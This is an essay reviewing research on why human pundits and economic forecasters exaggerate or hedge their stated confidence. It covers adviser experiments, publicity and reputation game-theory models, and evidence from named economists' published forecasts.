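*We're Swayed by Confidence More than Expertise* (Ariely, 2009) describes how each adviser divided 100% among a set of weight ranges. A cautious adviser might put 70% on 170–179 pounds and 15% on each adjacent range, while a bolder one might put 100% on 170–179. Before choosing an adviser, buyers saw the percentages but not the weight ranges, so they knew how sure each adviser was but not what the advice would be.

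More confident advisers found more buyers from the start. Over the rounds, advisers' answers became more precise but not more accurate. In the later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong before, but their preference for confidence outweighed this.

Advisers' answers did not become steadily more precise when buyers could only accept or refuse the advice of a single adviser. Practice at guessing weights could have made advisers surer of themselves, but those without rivals presumably got as much practice as those with rivals. At least some of the confidence that competing advisers gained was therefore a response to competition.

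Buyers in this experiment had little information besides confidence and their memory of earlier rounds. Television viewers can also consider a pundit's arguments, credentials and political allegiance, so confidence may matter less to them. The experiment is closer to the market for investment newsletters, whose customers must pay before reading the advice.

Moore and Bazerman warn that politicians can get into a confidence "arms race", in which each tries to sound surer than the others. If all of them express maximum confidence, voters learn nothing from it. The same pressure can cause listeners to misread an honest forecaster. If listeners have learned that most pundits add 20 percentage points to what they believe, and subtract 20 to correct for it, they will interpret an honest 70% as 50%. The forecaster would then have to say 90% to convey 70%.

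Some advisers knowingly exaggerate their confidence. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, cite Van Zant's *Strategically overconfident (to a fault)*, among other work, as evidence that people overstate their certainty partly to make a good impression, and that they may have some reason to. Advisers need only expect a reward to try this, so a pundit who wrongly believes that audiences hate doubt will hide it even from those who would have welcomed it.

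Gaertig and Simmons note that some overconfident advice is sincere. Moore and Bazerman describe a theory that people who believe their own exaggerations are more convincing than those who know they are faking. If so, competition for attention would favour pundits who believe their own exaggerated claims.

### When listeners turn against confident advisers

Confidence can hurt a speaker's credibility once listeners discover a mistake. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues asked people to judge witnesses. According to The Psychologist, participants at first found a confident witness to a car accident more credible than an unconfident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident one more credible. The mistake had nothing to do with the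 accident, but it showed that the confident witness could be sure of something and still be wrong.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) argue that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy when they have no other information. Once they can also see how accurate a speaker has been, they give most credit to those who were confident when right and unsure when wrong. The researchers call this good calibration, although in forecasting the closer term would be discrimination.

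Sah and colleagues tried to explain why Tenney's participants had punished overconfidence while Price and Stone's had rewarded it. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. Each participant had a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen a full-body picture. Confident advisers claimed to be 95% sure on average, and unconfident ones 30%. For the first five photographs, accurate advisers were always right, and inaccurate ones were always off by 20 to 40 pounds. Participants learned the true weight after each estimate.

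Participants then rated their advisers' credibility on a five-point scale. Among accurate advisers, the confident ones scored higher (4.00 against 3.67), but among inaccurate advisers, they scored lower (2.23 against 2.84). Accuracy had a large effect on how far participants moved their own estimates towards the adviser's, while confidence had no significant effect.

In the second study, 377 people did a similar task with five photographs. Some learned after each one how accurate the adviser had been, some never learned, and some could pay to find out. The table shows the credibility ratings from the first two groups.

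| What participants learned | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser was right every time | 4.41 | 4.27 |
| The adviser was wrong every time | 2.39 | 2.98 |
| Nothing about the adviser's accuracy | 3.54 | 3.20 |

Without feedback, participants rated confident advisers only slightly higher than unconfident ones but followed them much more closely. On average, they moved their estimates 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's figure, compared with 60% for an unconfident adviser. People may therefore say they are wary of an untested expert and still follow the expert's advice.

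Participants who had to pay for feedback bought it only about 22% of the time, and 56% never bought it. Only 35% of those with a confident adviser ever bought feedback, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. Those who didn't pay moved 83% of the way towards a confident adviser's figure and 42% of the way towards an unconfident one's. Among those who did pay, the adviser's confidence made no difference to how far they moved, although people who choose to buy feedback may be less easily swayed to begin with.

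Participants may have had sensible reasons to decline feedback. They had to give up one lottery ticket for it, half the most they could win on a photograph, and it arrived too late to help with that photograph. But they had more to learn by checking the confident advisers. An adviser who claims to be 95% sure should be wrong only one time in 20, so a single miss strongly suggests overconfidence. A miss reveals much less about an adviser who claims to be 30% sure, who should be wrong most of the time anyway.

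The size of the errors helps to explain why Price and Stone's experiment got a different result even though its students had feedback. In the experiments by Sah and colleagues, an adviser who was 95% sure missed five times in a row, which would happen to a well-calibrated adviser in about one in three million runs of five forecasts. Price and Stone's adviser was much less obviously overconfident. If that adviser's stated confidence averaged 90%, two or three misses would be expected in 24 forecasts, and there were six. A calibrated adviser would do so badly only about 3% of the time, but few people keep count carefully enough to notice. Sah and colleagues add that Price and Stone's students made no forecasts of their own and apparently had no money at stake, so they may have paid less attention. A pundit who exaggerates moderately could therefore go undetected for a long time.

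### Uncertain advice from confident advisers

An adviser can confidently say that an outcome is uncertain. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons distinguished between advisers who seemed unsure of themselves and advice that acknowledged uncertainty in the outcome. They ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants, many of whom predicted sports results using advice drawn from betting markets.

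*Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a blog post that quotes the paper at length, gives the tested wordings. Participants thought less of advisers who began with "I am not sure but". They rated both "There is a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win the game" and "about a 57% chance" above a flat statement that the Cubs would win, but "probably" did worse. More than 80% of participants chose an adviser who gave an approximate probability over one who made a flat prediction.

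Gaertig and Simmons then tested whether people act on such advice. In 12 studies with 17,615 participants, people made their own forecasts and then saw an adviser's best guess. Some saw only the guess, such as a combined score of 45 points in a football game. Others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance that the total would fall between 30 and 60. In 11 of the 12 studies, people who saw the range were more likely to follow the advice, although the difference was not always statistically significant. In 10 studies the adviser was a statistical model, so the results may not fully apply to human pundits.

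Participants in Gaertig and Simmons's 2018 studies preferred probabilities such as 73% or 85% to ones close to 50%, according to INSEAD Knowledge. An adviser who believes 55% may therefore gain approval by saying 85%, even if saying "certain" would lose it. Price and Stone's results fit this, since their students chose between two sets of probabilities, such as 65% and 80%, and preferred the more extreme set. The 2018 studies give forecasters a good reason not to claim certainty about a baseball game, but Gaertig and Simmons go too far in concluding that advisers have no realistic incentive to be overconfident.

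Listeners also consider how predictable the subject is. According to *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, a paper on climate projections, people generally want the most precise forecast they think the subject allows. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reports that most people expect precision in medicine but not in political forecasting, and may distrust precise predictions about things that vary a lot. Sports fans know that favourites often lose, which may be why Gaertig and Simmons's participants disliked certainty. An audience that thinks wars or recessions are predictable would be more easily impressed by a certain forecast.

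The effect of confidence also depends on the listener. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones. Reflectiveness made no difference when the situation itself was highly certain. In Price and Stone's third experiment, however, people with more "need for cognition" (enjoyment of hard thinking) seemed to like the overconfident adviser more. The two traits differ, since someone can enjoy thinking without stopping to question a first impression. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that an intellectual audience will see through overconfidence.

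Some public figures have done well by being open about uncertainty. Smith and Wooten report that the statistician Nate Silver gave Barack Obama a 75% chance of re-election in 2012. When a television pundit criticized the forecast, Silver offered a $1,000 charity bet to anyone who thought the race was a toss-up. He was confident in his estimate without being certain that Obama would win. Moore and Bazerman report that Jeff Bezos warned early investors in Amazon that they had a 70% chance of losing all their money. Both men succeeded, which is partly why people still tell these stories, and others may have been just as frank and failed.

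Some clients would still rather not hear about uncertainty. The 2022 blog post, written by someone who makes population projections for local councils, reports that planners usually want a single figure for each year, partly because uncertainty is difficult to explain to elected politicians. A planner may understand that a projection is uncertain and still need a number to put in a report.

### How often audiences can see the errors

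Together, the experiments suggest that listeners punish overconfidence when a speaker's errors are large and easy to see. Otherwise, confidence usually helps, unless the speaker claims certainty about something listeners know is unpredictable.

Sah and colleagues think that audiences can readily check the predictions of weather forecasters and sports tipsters, but that those of political candidates and management consultants are often too vague, too conditional or too far in the future to check. Moore and Bazerman give the example of Joe Biden's promise to "build back better" from the pandemic. This was safer than promising a specific rate of economic growth, because nobody could show that he had missed the target.

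Most political and economic punditry is more like the promise than the weather forecast. Even when pundits make clear predictions, checking them takes work that few viewers will do. The Hamilton College students searched more than a year of columns and broadcasts and still found too few predictions to judge most commentators individually.

Television also conveys confidence in ways that nobody can score for accuracy. According to Moore and Bazerman, a loud voice, an expansive posture and frequent interruptions make a speaker seem sure. They cite experiments in which how assertive people sounded was only weakly related to how confident they said they were. A guest could therefore give a modest probability in a loud voice and still seem certain to viewers.

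Clear and prompt results may not be enough either. Twitter users made the vast majority of their baseball predictions the day before the game, so their followers soon knew who had won. Accuracy was still associated with far fewer extra followers than confidence was, even if the study understated accuracy's importance. Followers could see whether a given prediction had come true, but they had no running total to compare with the next confident tweet. In the weight-guessing market, buyers remembered who had been wrong but often chose confident advisers anyway. Listeners probably need to see a speaker's whole record when they decide whom to believe, and published scorecards try to provide it.

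In laboratory experiments such as Gaertig and Simmons's, participants read whatever advice the researchers show them, but a pundit first has to get noticed. People who read both may trust a forecast of a 57% chance more than a flat prediction, but the flat prediction may still reach more people because an editor puts it in the headline.

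## Why rewards for being noticed push stated forecasts apart

A pundit who wants attention has to stand out from other pundits as well as sound sure. If every economist on television expects growth of 3%, one more who says 3% will get little credit for being right. One who says 5% will probably be wrong, but won't have to share the credit if right. In some of the game theory models economists have built of forecasters responding to each other, people state very different forecasts even though they all privately believe the same thing.

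### Accuracy and publicity

Laster, Bennett and Geoum, in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tried to explain why many economists publish forecasts far from the consensus. The consensus is public, and over time it beats nearly every individual, so anyone who wanted only to be accurate could copy it. They proposed that employers want publicity as well as accuracy. Business Week used to profile the economist with the most accurate forecast for the previous year, and printed a photograph and the firm's name. The newsletter Blue Chip Economic Indicators held an annual dinner for its winner. Reporters had little reason to name the worst forecasters, since firms took part for the favourable coverage.

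In the model, N forecasters predict a number such as next year's growth. They all agree on the probability of each possible value, and each knows how many others are predicting it. A forecaster who predicts x can expect a wage of

w* − s(μ − x)² + bP · f(x)/n(x)

where:

- w* is the base wage, the expected pay of someone who predicts μ, before any publicity bonus;
- μ is the mean of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities;
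- s is how heavily the employer penalizes inaccuracy;
- b is how strongly the forecaster's pay depends on publicity;
- P is the value of the publicity from a correct forecast;
- f(x) is the probability that the outcome is x;
- n(x) is the number of forecasters predicting x, who split the publicity if they are right.

If only accuracy pays, b is zero and the last term disappears. The penalty is smallest when x equals μ, so everyone predicts μ.

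If only publicity pays, s is zero and forecasters look for the value with the highest f(x)/n(x), the chance of being right divided by the number of people sharing the credit. Suppose this ratio is higher for one value than for another. Some forecasters will switch to the better value, which raises n(x) there and lowers the ratio, until no value is better than any other. The ratio must then be the same everywhere. Since the probabilities add up to 1 and the forecasters add up to N, it must equal 1/N, which gives

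n(x) = N · f(x)

The spread of forecasts therefore matches the probabilities that all the forecasters believe. Suppose 100 forecasters agree that growth has a 40% chance of being 3%, a 20% chance each of being 2% or 4%, and a 10% chance each of being 1% or 5%. If they all say 3%, each can expect 0.4% of the publicity. Someone who switches to 5% has only a 10% chance of being right but would then get all the publicity, for an expected share of 10%, or 25 times as much. Others will follow until ten people are saying 5%.

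| Growth | Probability | Forecasters if only accuracy pays | If both pay | If only publicity pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| 2% | 20% | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| 3% | 40% | 100 | 62 | 40 |
| 4% | 20% | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| 5% | 10% | 0 | 3 | 10 |

When forecasters are paid for both accuracy and publicity, the number who predict x is P · f(x) / (k + r(x − μ)²), where r is s/b and k is the constant that makes the numbers add up to N. The "both pay" column assumes that predicting one point away from the mean costs a forecaster as much as the publicity bonus that someone who predicts 3% can expect.

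The economists agree about growth, although the last column makes it look as if they don't. The average forecast is still 3%, because if too many economists made high forecasts, low ones would become more rewarding and some would switch. Laster and colleagues show that the average is unbiased whenever the probabilities are symmetrical around the mean, and nearly unbiased when they are roughly symmetrical. The model also implies that forecasters who gain most from publicity will stray furthest from the consensus. The same researchers tested this on economists' published forecasts.

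### Ten forecasters with the same belief

The same pressure affects probabilities. In *Probability elicitation, scoring rules, and competition among forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler found that a forecaster who cares about their score under a proper scoring rule but also wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%.

In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and a rival says 90%. If the first forecaster says 80%, they will beat the rival only if the event doesn't happen, which they think is 20% likely. Saying 91% raises their estimated chance of winning to 80%, because they will then be closer if the event happens. The exaggeration worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.012, so even a very small bonus for winning would justify it. The rival can respond with 92%, and if only winning matters,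 both will keep raising their forecasts until they tie at 100%.

With more forecasters, some go to the opposite extreme. Suppose ten forecasters all believe an event has a 70% chance, and those closest to the outcome share a prize. If all ten say 70%, they always tie, and each expects a tenth of the prize. But if one says 71% while the others say 70%, that forecaster wins the whole prize whenever the event happens, so the ten won't all keep reporting what they believe.

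Now suppose seven say 100% and three say 0%. Each of the seven has a 70% chance of sharing the prize seven ways, and each of the three has a 30% chance of sharing it three ways. Everyone again expects a tenth of the prize, but this time nobody gains by moving:

- Someone who moves from 100% to 0% would share with three others and expect 0.3/4, or 7.5% of the prize.
- Someone who moves from 0% to 100% would share with seven others and expect 0.7/8, or 8.75%.
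- Someone who moves to 70%, or to anything else between the extremes, would get nothing, because a forecaster at 0% or 100% would always be closer.

Game theorists call this an equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. No other division of these ten forecasters is stable. If eight said 100%, one of them would gain by moving to 0%, and if only six did, someone at 0% would gain by joining them.

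The average forecast is still 70%, although none of the forecasters says 70%. A viewer who hears one forecaster learns nothing about what that person believes, since those who say 0% and those who say 100% hold the same view. The forecasters' average expected Brier score is 0.42, twice what it would be if they were honest. None of them expects a larger share of the prize than if all ten had been honest.

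Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games*. If there are enough forecasters and they share beliefs, they all end up stating 0% or 100%, and the share stating 100% is close to the probability they all assign to the event. The same happens if forecasters choose at random which extreme to state, so they don't need to agree on who will say 0%. In contests over several events, each forecaster claims certainty about every event.

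Some real competitors think this way. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, to predict the results of college basketball games. Witkowski and colleagues report that he modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then looked for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Winner-take-all contests, which reward only the forecaster closest to the outcome, don't always encourage exaggeration. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, show that a forecaster who is far better than the rest may do best to sound less sure. In one of their examples, the best forecaster is 90% confident about how each of 32 or more events will turn out, while the others know nothing and say 50%. The best forecaster is more likely to win by stating 70%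 than by stating something close to 90%, because this makes an unlucky defeat less likely, even though it gives a worse score on average. Monroe and colleagues also found that two forecasters will be roughly honest if each has a chance of winning but is unsure enough about the other's forecasts and the outcomes.

The pressure to exaggerate should therefore be strongest on forecasters who would otherwise lose. A newcomer may have more to gain from an extreme prediction than a star with an excellent record. But this applies only if someone tracks forecasters' accuracy, and few pundits have a published lead in accuracy to protect.

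### Why wanting to seem well informed has the opposite effect

Forecasters also want their predictions to make them look well informed. This reputational incentive can pull forecasts towards the consensus. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) explain how this happens when forecasters have some private evidence but don't know how good it is.

Suppose the public expects growth of 3%, and a forecaster's private evidence points to 7%. If the two sources are equally reliable, the honest forecast is 5%, halfway between them. Listeners who know the public expectation and assume the forecaster is honest can work out that the private evidence pointed to 7%. They will later judge the forecaster by how close that evidence came to actual growth.

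The forecaster's best guess is that growth will be 5%. If it is, private evidence for 7% will look poor, so the forecaster would rather listeners thought the evidence had pointed to 5%. An honest forecaster with evidence for 5% would say 4%, halfway between 3% and 5%, so this forecaster says 4% too.

In general, if an honest forecast lies a fraction w of the way from the public expectation to the private evidence, a forecaster whom listeners take at face value will go only w² of the way. Here w is a half, so the forecaster goes a quarter of the way from 3% to 7%.

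Listeners who understand this motive will stop taking forecasts at face value. But if they could correct for the shading and recover the private evidence, forecasters would again want to disguise it. Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that forecasters who care only about this kind of reputation can't convey everything they know. In one equilibrium, they say only whether their evidence points above or below the public expectation. If the public expectation in the example has a standard deviation of two percentage points, a listener who hears "above" should expect growth of about 4.1%, whether the evidence pointed to 3.5% or 7%.

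The result depends on how listeners judge forecasters and on what forecasters know about their own ability. If listeners judged forecasts only by how close they came to the outcome, forecasters would do best to report what they believe. But people with better evidence have more reason to depart from the public expectation, so a bold forecast can be a sign of ability. Forecasters who know they are good therefore have a reason to exaggerate.

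In the same paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen analyse a winner-take-all contest among a very large number of forecasters with private evidence. The forecaster in the example would say about 5.5% in this contest. Moving slightly away from 5% hardly reduces the chance of being right, because the forecaster considers nearby values almost as likely. But the other forecasters also give some weight to the public expectation of 3%, so a forecast further from it has fewer rivals.

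These contestants still reveal what they know, unlike the ten forecasters who shared one belief. A reader who understands the contest can work out that a contestant who states 5.5% would honestly forecast 5%, but one who takes the stated figure literally will expect too much growth.

### The exact balance that produces honesty

Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2013), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, combine the two motives in one model. They let θ (theta) stand for the weight a forecaster gives to reputation divided by the weight given to winning. Forecasts are honest only when

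θ = ½ · τν/(τ + ν)

where τ (tau) is the precision of the private evidence and ν (nu) is the precision of the public expectation. Precision is 1 divided by the variance, so it is higher when there is less uncertainty. Below this value of θ, forecasters exaggerate their private evidence. Above it, they shade towards the public expectation.

In the growth example, where the two sources are equally precise, a forecaster who cares only about winning says 5.5%. When the concerns for winning and reputation exactly balance, the forecaster honestly says 5%. Doubling the relative weight on reputation from there lowers the forecast to 4.5%. As that weight approaches four times its balancing value, the forecast falls to 3% and reveals nothing about what the forecaster knows. Beyond that point, forecasters can convey at most a rough indication of what they know, as when they care only about reputation.

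The balance depends on the quality of the evidence, so incentives that make someone honest about inflation may not make them honest about elections. Even on one subject, a forecaster's mix of motives would produce exact honesty only by luck. But a forecaster near the balance would be nearly honest, so the model doesn't imply that most public forecasts are badly distorted.

Marinovic and colleagues also point out that forecasts may convey more information when forecasters are ranked against each other than when they are protecting their reputations. A sophisticated listener can still infer what a forecaster knows from an exaggerated forecast, but may not be able to from a very cautious one.

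### A laboratory test of reputational forecasting

These theories are hard to test on real forecasters because researchers can't see the forecasters' private evidence. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) avoided this problem by supplying the evidence themselves. At Bocconi University in Milan, 94 participants played 64 rounds as either reporters or evaluators.

Each round used a ball with a coloured shell and a hidden core, each blue or orange. The ball was equally likely to come from either of two urns. In the informative urn, the shell always matched the core, and in the other, the shell's colour was unrelated to the core's. The reporter chose what to tell the evaluator about the shell. The evaluator then saw the core and estimated the chance that the ball came from the informative urn. The reporter earned more when this estimate was higher, and so had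 an incentive to seem well informed.

Most of the cores were blue. Reporters with an orange shell could say "orange" or "blue", while those with a blue shell had to say "blue". When 60% of the cores were blue, an orange shell meant a two-thirds chance of an orange core, so honesty could be the better choice if evaluators expected it. When 80% were blue, the core was more likely to be blue even if the shell was orange, so saying "blue" was the better choice whatever evaluators believed.

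After some practice, reporters planned to tell the truth 49% of the time when 60% of the cores were blue and 37% of the time when 80% were. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but many reporters misreported even in the more uncertain 60% case, where honesty paid slightly better given how the evaluators actually behaved. About 41% of reporters misreported most of the time in both conditions, and another 30% mostly told the truth in both.

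The evaluators failed to adjust for the reporters' incentives. Reporters with an orange shell were more likely to say "blue" when 80% of the cores were blue, so evaluators in that condition should have given less weight to whether a report of "blue" matched the core. Instead, they rated a correct "blue" an average of 26 points higher than an incorrect one, compared with 19 points higher in the more uncertain condition. Meloso and colleagues show that evaluators would behave this way if they mistook accuracy for honesty.

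In another version, computers evaluated the reports, treating each one as truthful and calculating the probabilities correctly. When 60% of the cores were blue, reporters learned to tell the truth. In Bocconi University's *Why Pundits Can Be Unreliable*, Nunnari recommends judging experts by how accurate their statements turn out to be, and Ottaviani advises firms to trust experts more when the subject is more uncertain.

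The experiment is good evidence that people will suppress a surprising signal to look well informed. It provides little evidence about exaggeration, because reporters with a blue shell weren't allowed to claim an orange one, and nobody competed for a prize. Landgraf's strategy shows that people may exaggerate to try to win, but it is a single case.

### Imitating experts by choosing when to speak

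Forecasters also choose when to make a prediction. Smirnov and Starkov (2026), in *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk*, model an analyst who is either an expert or a "quack". An expert may discover the answer before the event, while a quack never learns anything. The analyst knows which type he is, but the audience doesn't. He can make one prediction or stay silent, and he cares about his reputation both before and after the outcome is known.

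Quacks have to behave like experts. If only experts spoke on a certain date, anyone who spoke then would gain a perfect reputation, so quacks would speak then too. In equilibrium, quacks therefore predict on every date when experts do, and some quacks stay silent, like experts who have learned nothing.

Experts will speak as soon as they know the answer only if an early correct prediction earns more credit than a late one. A quack who waits gives up some of this credit, so waiting must have another benefit, which is a better reputation in the meantime. The model therefore has three consequences:

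- Early predictions are more reliable than late ones, because a larger share of them come from experts.
- Making a prediction lowers an analyst's reputation until the outcome is known.
- An analyst who stays silent gradually gains reputation.

Quacks accept the immediate loss because a lucky guess could make them stars. Smirnov and Starkov show that predictions will be spread over time only if the rewards at the top are large enough. Roughly, if the odds that an analyst is an expert double, the analyst's reward must at least double. Otherwise, all predictions come on a single date. They argue that financial analysis is this kind of market because the analysts with the best reputations earn disproportionately more.

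This is another way for stated forecasts to differ from beliefs. The ten forecasters in the earlier example exaggerated something they knew, but a quack predicts without any evidence. A longer public record would help expose quacks, since in the model experts are never wrong when they speak and a single error identifies a quack. Real experts also make mistakes, so exposing a real quack usually takes many predictions.

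### Which assumptions fit television and social media

Public debate resembles these models in some ways. A few people get a disproportionate share of the attention, and Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest that the public finds it easier to remember who came first than how large each forecaster's errors were. On social media, forecasters can see what others are predicting before making their own predictions, as in Laster and colleagues' model. They can also repost a prediction that came true and say nothing about their failures, much as the business press praised winners and ignored losers.

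The publicity model's least realistic assumption is that someone checks the outcome. Only forecasters who turn out to be right get attention in the model, so a forecaster won't choose a value with no chance of occurring. On television, much of the attention comes when the forecaster speaks. If attention depended only on being different, f(x) would drop out of the wage formula and the bonus would be bP/n(x). In the growth example, with no reward for accuracy, the 100 forecasters would spread out evenly, 20 at each value from 1% to 5%. Some would soon move to 9% or −4%, since an unlikely forecast would attract as much attention as a likely one.

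Averaging can cancel the exaggeration in the original example only because the prize depends on the outcome. Suppose instead that a programme always books one guest who says an event will happen and one who says it won't, however likely the event is. The ten forecasters who believe the probability is 70% would then split into two groups of five, because that gives them equal chances of an invitation. Their average forecast would be 50% whatever they believed, and viewers would think the event was a toss-up.

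Some evidence suggests that visibility helps forecasters' careers regardless of their accuracy. Smirnov and Starkov cite a study by Rees, Sharp and Twedt (2015), which found that media citations affected financial analysts' careers even after controlling for the analysts' accuracy.

The reputational theory assumes that listeners know what the public already expects, infer the forecaster's private evidence, and later compare that evidence with the outcome. Few television viewers do this, though employers, clients and fellow economists might. Forecasters who mainly want the respect of those groups have reason to stay near the consensus. The incentive to depart from the consensus is stronger for forecasters who depend on invitations and followers.

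When nobody checks outcomes, reputational models can predict either conformity or exaggeration. Marinovic and colleagues note that forecasters who don't know their own ability, and care only about reputation, would repeat the public expectation if nobody saw the outcome. But they also describe a model by Prendergast and Stole (1996) in which managers who know how good their information is exaggerate it when nobody checks. Pundits who are sure of their own talent are closer to these managers. So are impostors who know they have none, if the audience takes boldness as a sign of ability. The experiments on confident advisers suggest that audiences often take confidence as a sign of ability, especially when they have no record to check.

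The idea that silence builds a reputation also fits television poorly. It may hold for an analyst whose clients notice when he declines to guess, but viewers don't notice a guest who never appears. A pundit who waits for good evidence may lose the slot to someone who doesn't. Since incompetent pundits could lose the slot by waiting and run little risk of being found out, they would have more reason to speak early than Smirnov and Starkov's quacks do, so viewers may learn little about a pundit's competence from an early prediction.

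All these models assume that forecasters choose their statements strategically, but sincere overconfidence could produce a similar spread of forecasts. Forecasters who overrate their private evidence will stray too far from the consensus, just as contestants trying to win do. Marinovic and colleagues accept that overconfidence could explain the exaggeration they found in economists' forecasts. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to compare forecasters who predict the same thing but gain different amounts from publicity. Strategic forecasters should stray further from the consensus when they gain more from publicity, but overconfidence alone gives no reason to expect this.

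## Evidence from economists who forecast under their own names

For decades, newspapers and newsletters have printed economists' forecasts next to the forecaster's name or employer, so researchers can check whether the economists who gain most from publicity, such as consultants who have to attract clients, stray furthest from the consensus.

### Growth forecasts in the Blue Chip survey

Laster and colleagues tested this using the forecasts of the following year's US economic growth that the newsletter Blue Chip Economic Indicators published each December from 1976 to 1995. This gave them 1,197 forecasts from 129 organisations, which they sorted into six kinds of employer with the help of the newsletter's editor.

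They expected industrial companies, which use forecasts for internal planning, to stay near the consensus, and independent forecasters to stray furthest. Banks and securities firms want publicity but also have to protect their credibility, so they should fall in between. The results mostly matched these predictions.

| Employer | Organisations | Average distance from the consensus (percentage points) |
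|---|---|---|
| Industrial corporations | 18 | 0.37 |
| Banks | 30 | 0.41 |
| Econometric modellers | 12 | 0.43 |
| Other | 17 | 0.45 |
| Securities firms | 14 | 0.52 |
| Independent forecasters | 38 | 0.82 |

If the consensus was 2.5%, a typical independent forecaster would have predicted about 1.7% or 3.3%, and a typical industrial economist about 2.1% or 2.9%. The differences between employers were far too large to be due to chance, and they hardly changed when the researchers accounted for forecasters disagreeing more in some years than in others.

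Independent forecasters were not consistently optimistic or pessimistic. On average, every group except "other" was within a tenth of a percentage point of the consensus. This supports the publicity model, in which forecasters spread out on both sides of the consensus. A group with its own theory of the economy would be more likely to err in one direction.

Forecasters who strayed from the consensus tended to be less accurate. Laster and colleagues measured accuracy by root mean squared error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses. The consensus forecast's error was 22% lower than the average forecaster's, and only one of 38 long-serving firms beat the consensus over the whole period. Four firms beat it in the first ten years and ten in the next nine, but none did so in both periods. About one firm would have done so by luck alone, so there is little sign of lasting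 skill. Independent forecasters had the largest errors of any group.

Attention-seeking doesn't account for all of the 22%, because averaging also cancels out honest mistakes. The consensus would beat most individuals even if every forecaster were sincere.

The comparison's main weakness is that economists choose their employers. Those with unorthodox views may be more likely to leave a bank and start their own firms, and a small consultancy may have less data and fewer colleagues to challenge a bad idea. Either would make independent forecasters differ more from the consensus, even if nobody exaggerated.

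### Owners and long-serving forecasters

Forecasters who name their firms after themselves gain personally whenever a newspaper mentions the firm. The economist Owen Lamont studied such people in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (2002), using forecasts of growth, unemployment and inflation that Business Week published between 1971 and 1992. He found that forecasters' predictions were further from the average of the others if they owned their firms or had been in the survey longer. Forecasters also became less accurate with experience, but this effect disappeared once Lamont accounted for ownership.

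Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, ran a similar test on the Wall Street Journal's panel of economists. Twice a year from 1982 to 2002, the panel predicted the interest rates on US Treasury bills and bonds six months ahead. From 1989 it also predicted the yen-dollar exchange rate. Denrell and Fang later used the same panel to study correct extreme predictions.

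Economists whose firms bore their names made interest rate forecasts that were 0.13 to 0.22 percentage points further from the average than other economists' were, and exchange rate forecasts that were about 1.7 yen further. The interest rate gap is substantial, since the standard deviation of the panel's forecasts was usually between 0.3 and 0.7 percentage points. Among independent forecasters whose firms had other names, the effect was clear only for bonds, and it was smaller. Small consultancies presumably have similar data and staff whether or not they carry the founder's name, so the difference between them points to publicity more directly than the Blue Chip comparison does.

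However, the differences between employers were no longer statistically significant when Mitchell and Pearce allowed for how far each economist usually was from the average forecast. This test relies on economists who changed employers, which happened only occasionally, so it could easily miss a real effect. Still, naturally bold economists may be the ones who found firms and name them after themselves.

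Independent forecasters on this panel also tended to predict lower interest rates and more yen to the dollar than other economists did. Laster and colleagues discuss a possible reason for such consistent leanings, which they call the "Rolodex hypothesis" after the desktop card index. Journalists who want a range of views may keep the numbers of a dependable optimist and a dependable pessimist, so a forecaster can gain by taking the same extreme position every time, right or wrong. But forecasters who sincerely believed that rates would fall would make the same predictions. Only 26 of the panel's regular members were independent forecasters, so a few people with firm views could have shifted the average.

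Lamont's finding about experience did not appear in the Wall Street Journal panel. Economists who had been on the panel for ten years made interest rate forecasts about 0.04 percentage points closer to the average than newcomers did. Jordi Pons-Novell, who studied unemployment forecasts from the Livingston survey, found differences between employers but no effect of experience. Experience is a weak test of the theory because either result could fit. Established economists might be bold because their jobs are safe or cautious because they have a reputation to lose.

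Most of the panel would have been more accurate if they had predicted no change. Of the 33 economists who took part in at least 20 surveys, eight beat a no-change forecast for Treasury bills, and none beat it for bonds or the yen. These results are consistent with forecasters exaggerating to get noticed, but also with forecasters honestly believing they could outguess the market.

### Whether bolder forecasters are less accurate

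Ashiya (2009), in *Strategic Bias and Professional Affiliations of Macroeconomic Forecasters*, argued that a test of the publicity model should check whether the forecasters who gain most from publicity are both further from the consensus and less accurate. In his view, Laster and colleagues had tested only distance from the consensus. He examined growth forecasts that 53 Japanese institutions made each December over 26 years. He expected research institutions to gain most from publicity, and trading companies, which forecast for their own planning, to gain least.

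In forecasts for the next fiscal year, research institutions were 0.13 percentage points further from the consensus than other institutions, and trading companies were 0.07 points closer. Research institutions stood out less in forecasts for the current year, by about 0.05 points. Ashiya had expected this because the media pay less attention to those forecasts. Forecasters also have less room to disagree when half the year's figures are already out.

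Ashiya's evidence on accuracy is weaker. Trading companies had smaller errors than other institutions, as he predicted. But research institutions' errors were only 0.04 percentage points larger than other institutions', with a standard error of 0.045, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Ashiya considers the results strong support for the publicity model, but only the trading companies' smaller errors are evidence that seeking publicity makes forecasts less accurate.

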